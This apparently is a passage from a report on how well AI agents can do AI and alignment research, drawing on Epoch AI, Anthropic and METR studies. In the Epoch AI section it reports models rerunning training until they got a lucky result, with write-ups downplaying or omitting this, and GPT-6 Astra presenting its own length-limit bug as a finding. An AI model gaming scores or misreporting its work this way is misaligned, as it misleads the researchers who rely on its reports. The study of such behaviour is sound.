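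On these two projects, then, a lack of engineering hours was not what kept the agents from producing a good paper. Two projects is a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on their own answer may judge other answers harshly. But the setup is close to how a senior might hope to use agents, by handing them a question and coming back a week later for the results.

Other evidence suggests that execution is still a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time.

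Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 called it fishing for better checkpoints. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

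Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. This is close to the opposite of *TasteVal*, because the idea is available and the model has to make it work. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the human method and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but stopped after several disappointing results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text.

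Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck. That seems right, but the difficulty was in interpreting bad results rather than writing code. Fable 5.1 had to decide whether the method was poor or its own version was faulty, the same question Ziegler and a housemate spent a week on. Answering it counts as execution but takes considerable judgement, so a junior who is good at it may be useful even to a team with plenty of agents.

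#### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, using the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

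The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Perez and Africa also locate the shortage at this step, which is called scoping. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An engineer who read a few of the outputs would have caught the mistake in minutes.

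*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if a team wants one agent to check another.

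Epoch AI's work is mostly data analysis and writing about AI, so the scores don't carry over directly to alignment experiments. But they fit the other results, in which models are close to or above expert level when a task has a clear score and less dependable when someone has to decide what counts as success.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows, with five papers, that an agent can even choose its own question and carry it through to a finished paper. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. The kind of research the agent produced depended heavily on the one or two sentences that set the area. If this holds more widely, a senior's most valuable contribution to a project may take little time to write down, though learning what to write may take years.

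### Agents on alignment questions

A benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026 tests judgement about alignment research in particular. For each of 92 pairs of safety experiment proposals, all written by Claude, a model has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers prefer. Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

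When researchers first rated the proposals, they agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. Anthropic then had them discuss the proposals, revise their scores and say how confident they were, and kept only the confident judgements as labels. So seniors may agree much less than a junior would suppose about which experiments are worth running. The benchmark measures agreement with the researchers, and nobody ran the experiments to see who was right.

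Agents did far better in another Anthropic experiment from 2026, which had a clear score. It tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's partly wrong answers, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability a method closed. Human researchers closed 23% of the gap after spending seven days improving existing methods, while a team of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97%.

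People had chosen the question and designed the score, and the agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Even so, the scarce work was designing a meaningful score, and once people had done that, a few junior engineers running variations by hand would have had little to add.

### Programmers with AI assistants

If writing code takes up most of a research project, faster coding should speed up research even when judgement stays the same. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, researchers said that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took up relatively little of a project. They all expected AI to speed up their field over the next five years mainly by automating engineering. If planning and interpretation take a fifth of a project, removing all the engineering time would make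 the project at most five times as fast. After that, only better or quicker judgement would help.

The first good trial of AI help found that it slowed developers down. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

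These programmers were very experienced, and the AI tools they used are long out of date, but the size of their mistake is still informative. If skilled programmers can misjudge their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, employers may also be wrong about whether engineering limits their teams and about how juniors work with agents.

METR's follow-up, published in 2026, suggested a speedup. Developers returning from the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some therefore stayed out of the trial, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

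A trial of junior engineers would now have the same problem, because few would agree to spend three months without a coding agent. Comparing mentors who have only agents with mentors who also have a fellow, as suggested for the fellowships, would avoid this.

Neither METR trial tested learning, which matters more for someone at the start of a career. Shen and Tamkin tested it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave a random half an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the other group averaged 67%. The assistant also didn't make programmers significantly faster at the tasks.

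The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The result fits what managers told MATS about juniors who accept an agent's code and build on it. The study tested people straight after a single short session with a chat assistant, so it can't show how a year of working with agents affects a junior, or whether research taste suffers in the same way as knowledge of a library. But Fable 5.1 also couldn't work out why something had failed when it abandoned a method that worked, and a junior who leaves all the debugging to an agent gets little practice at this.
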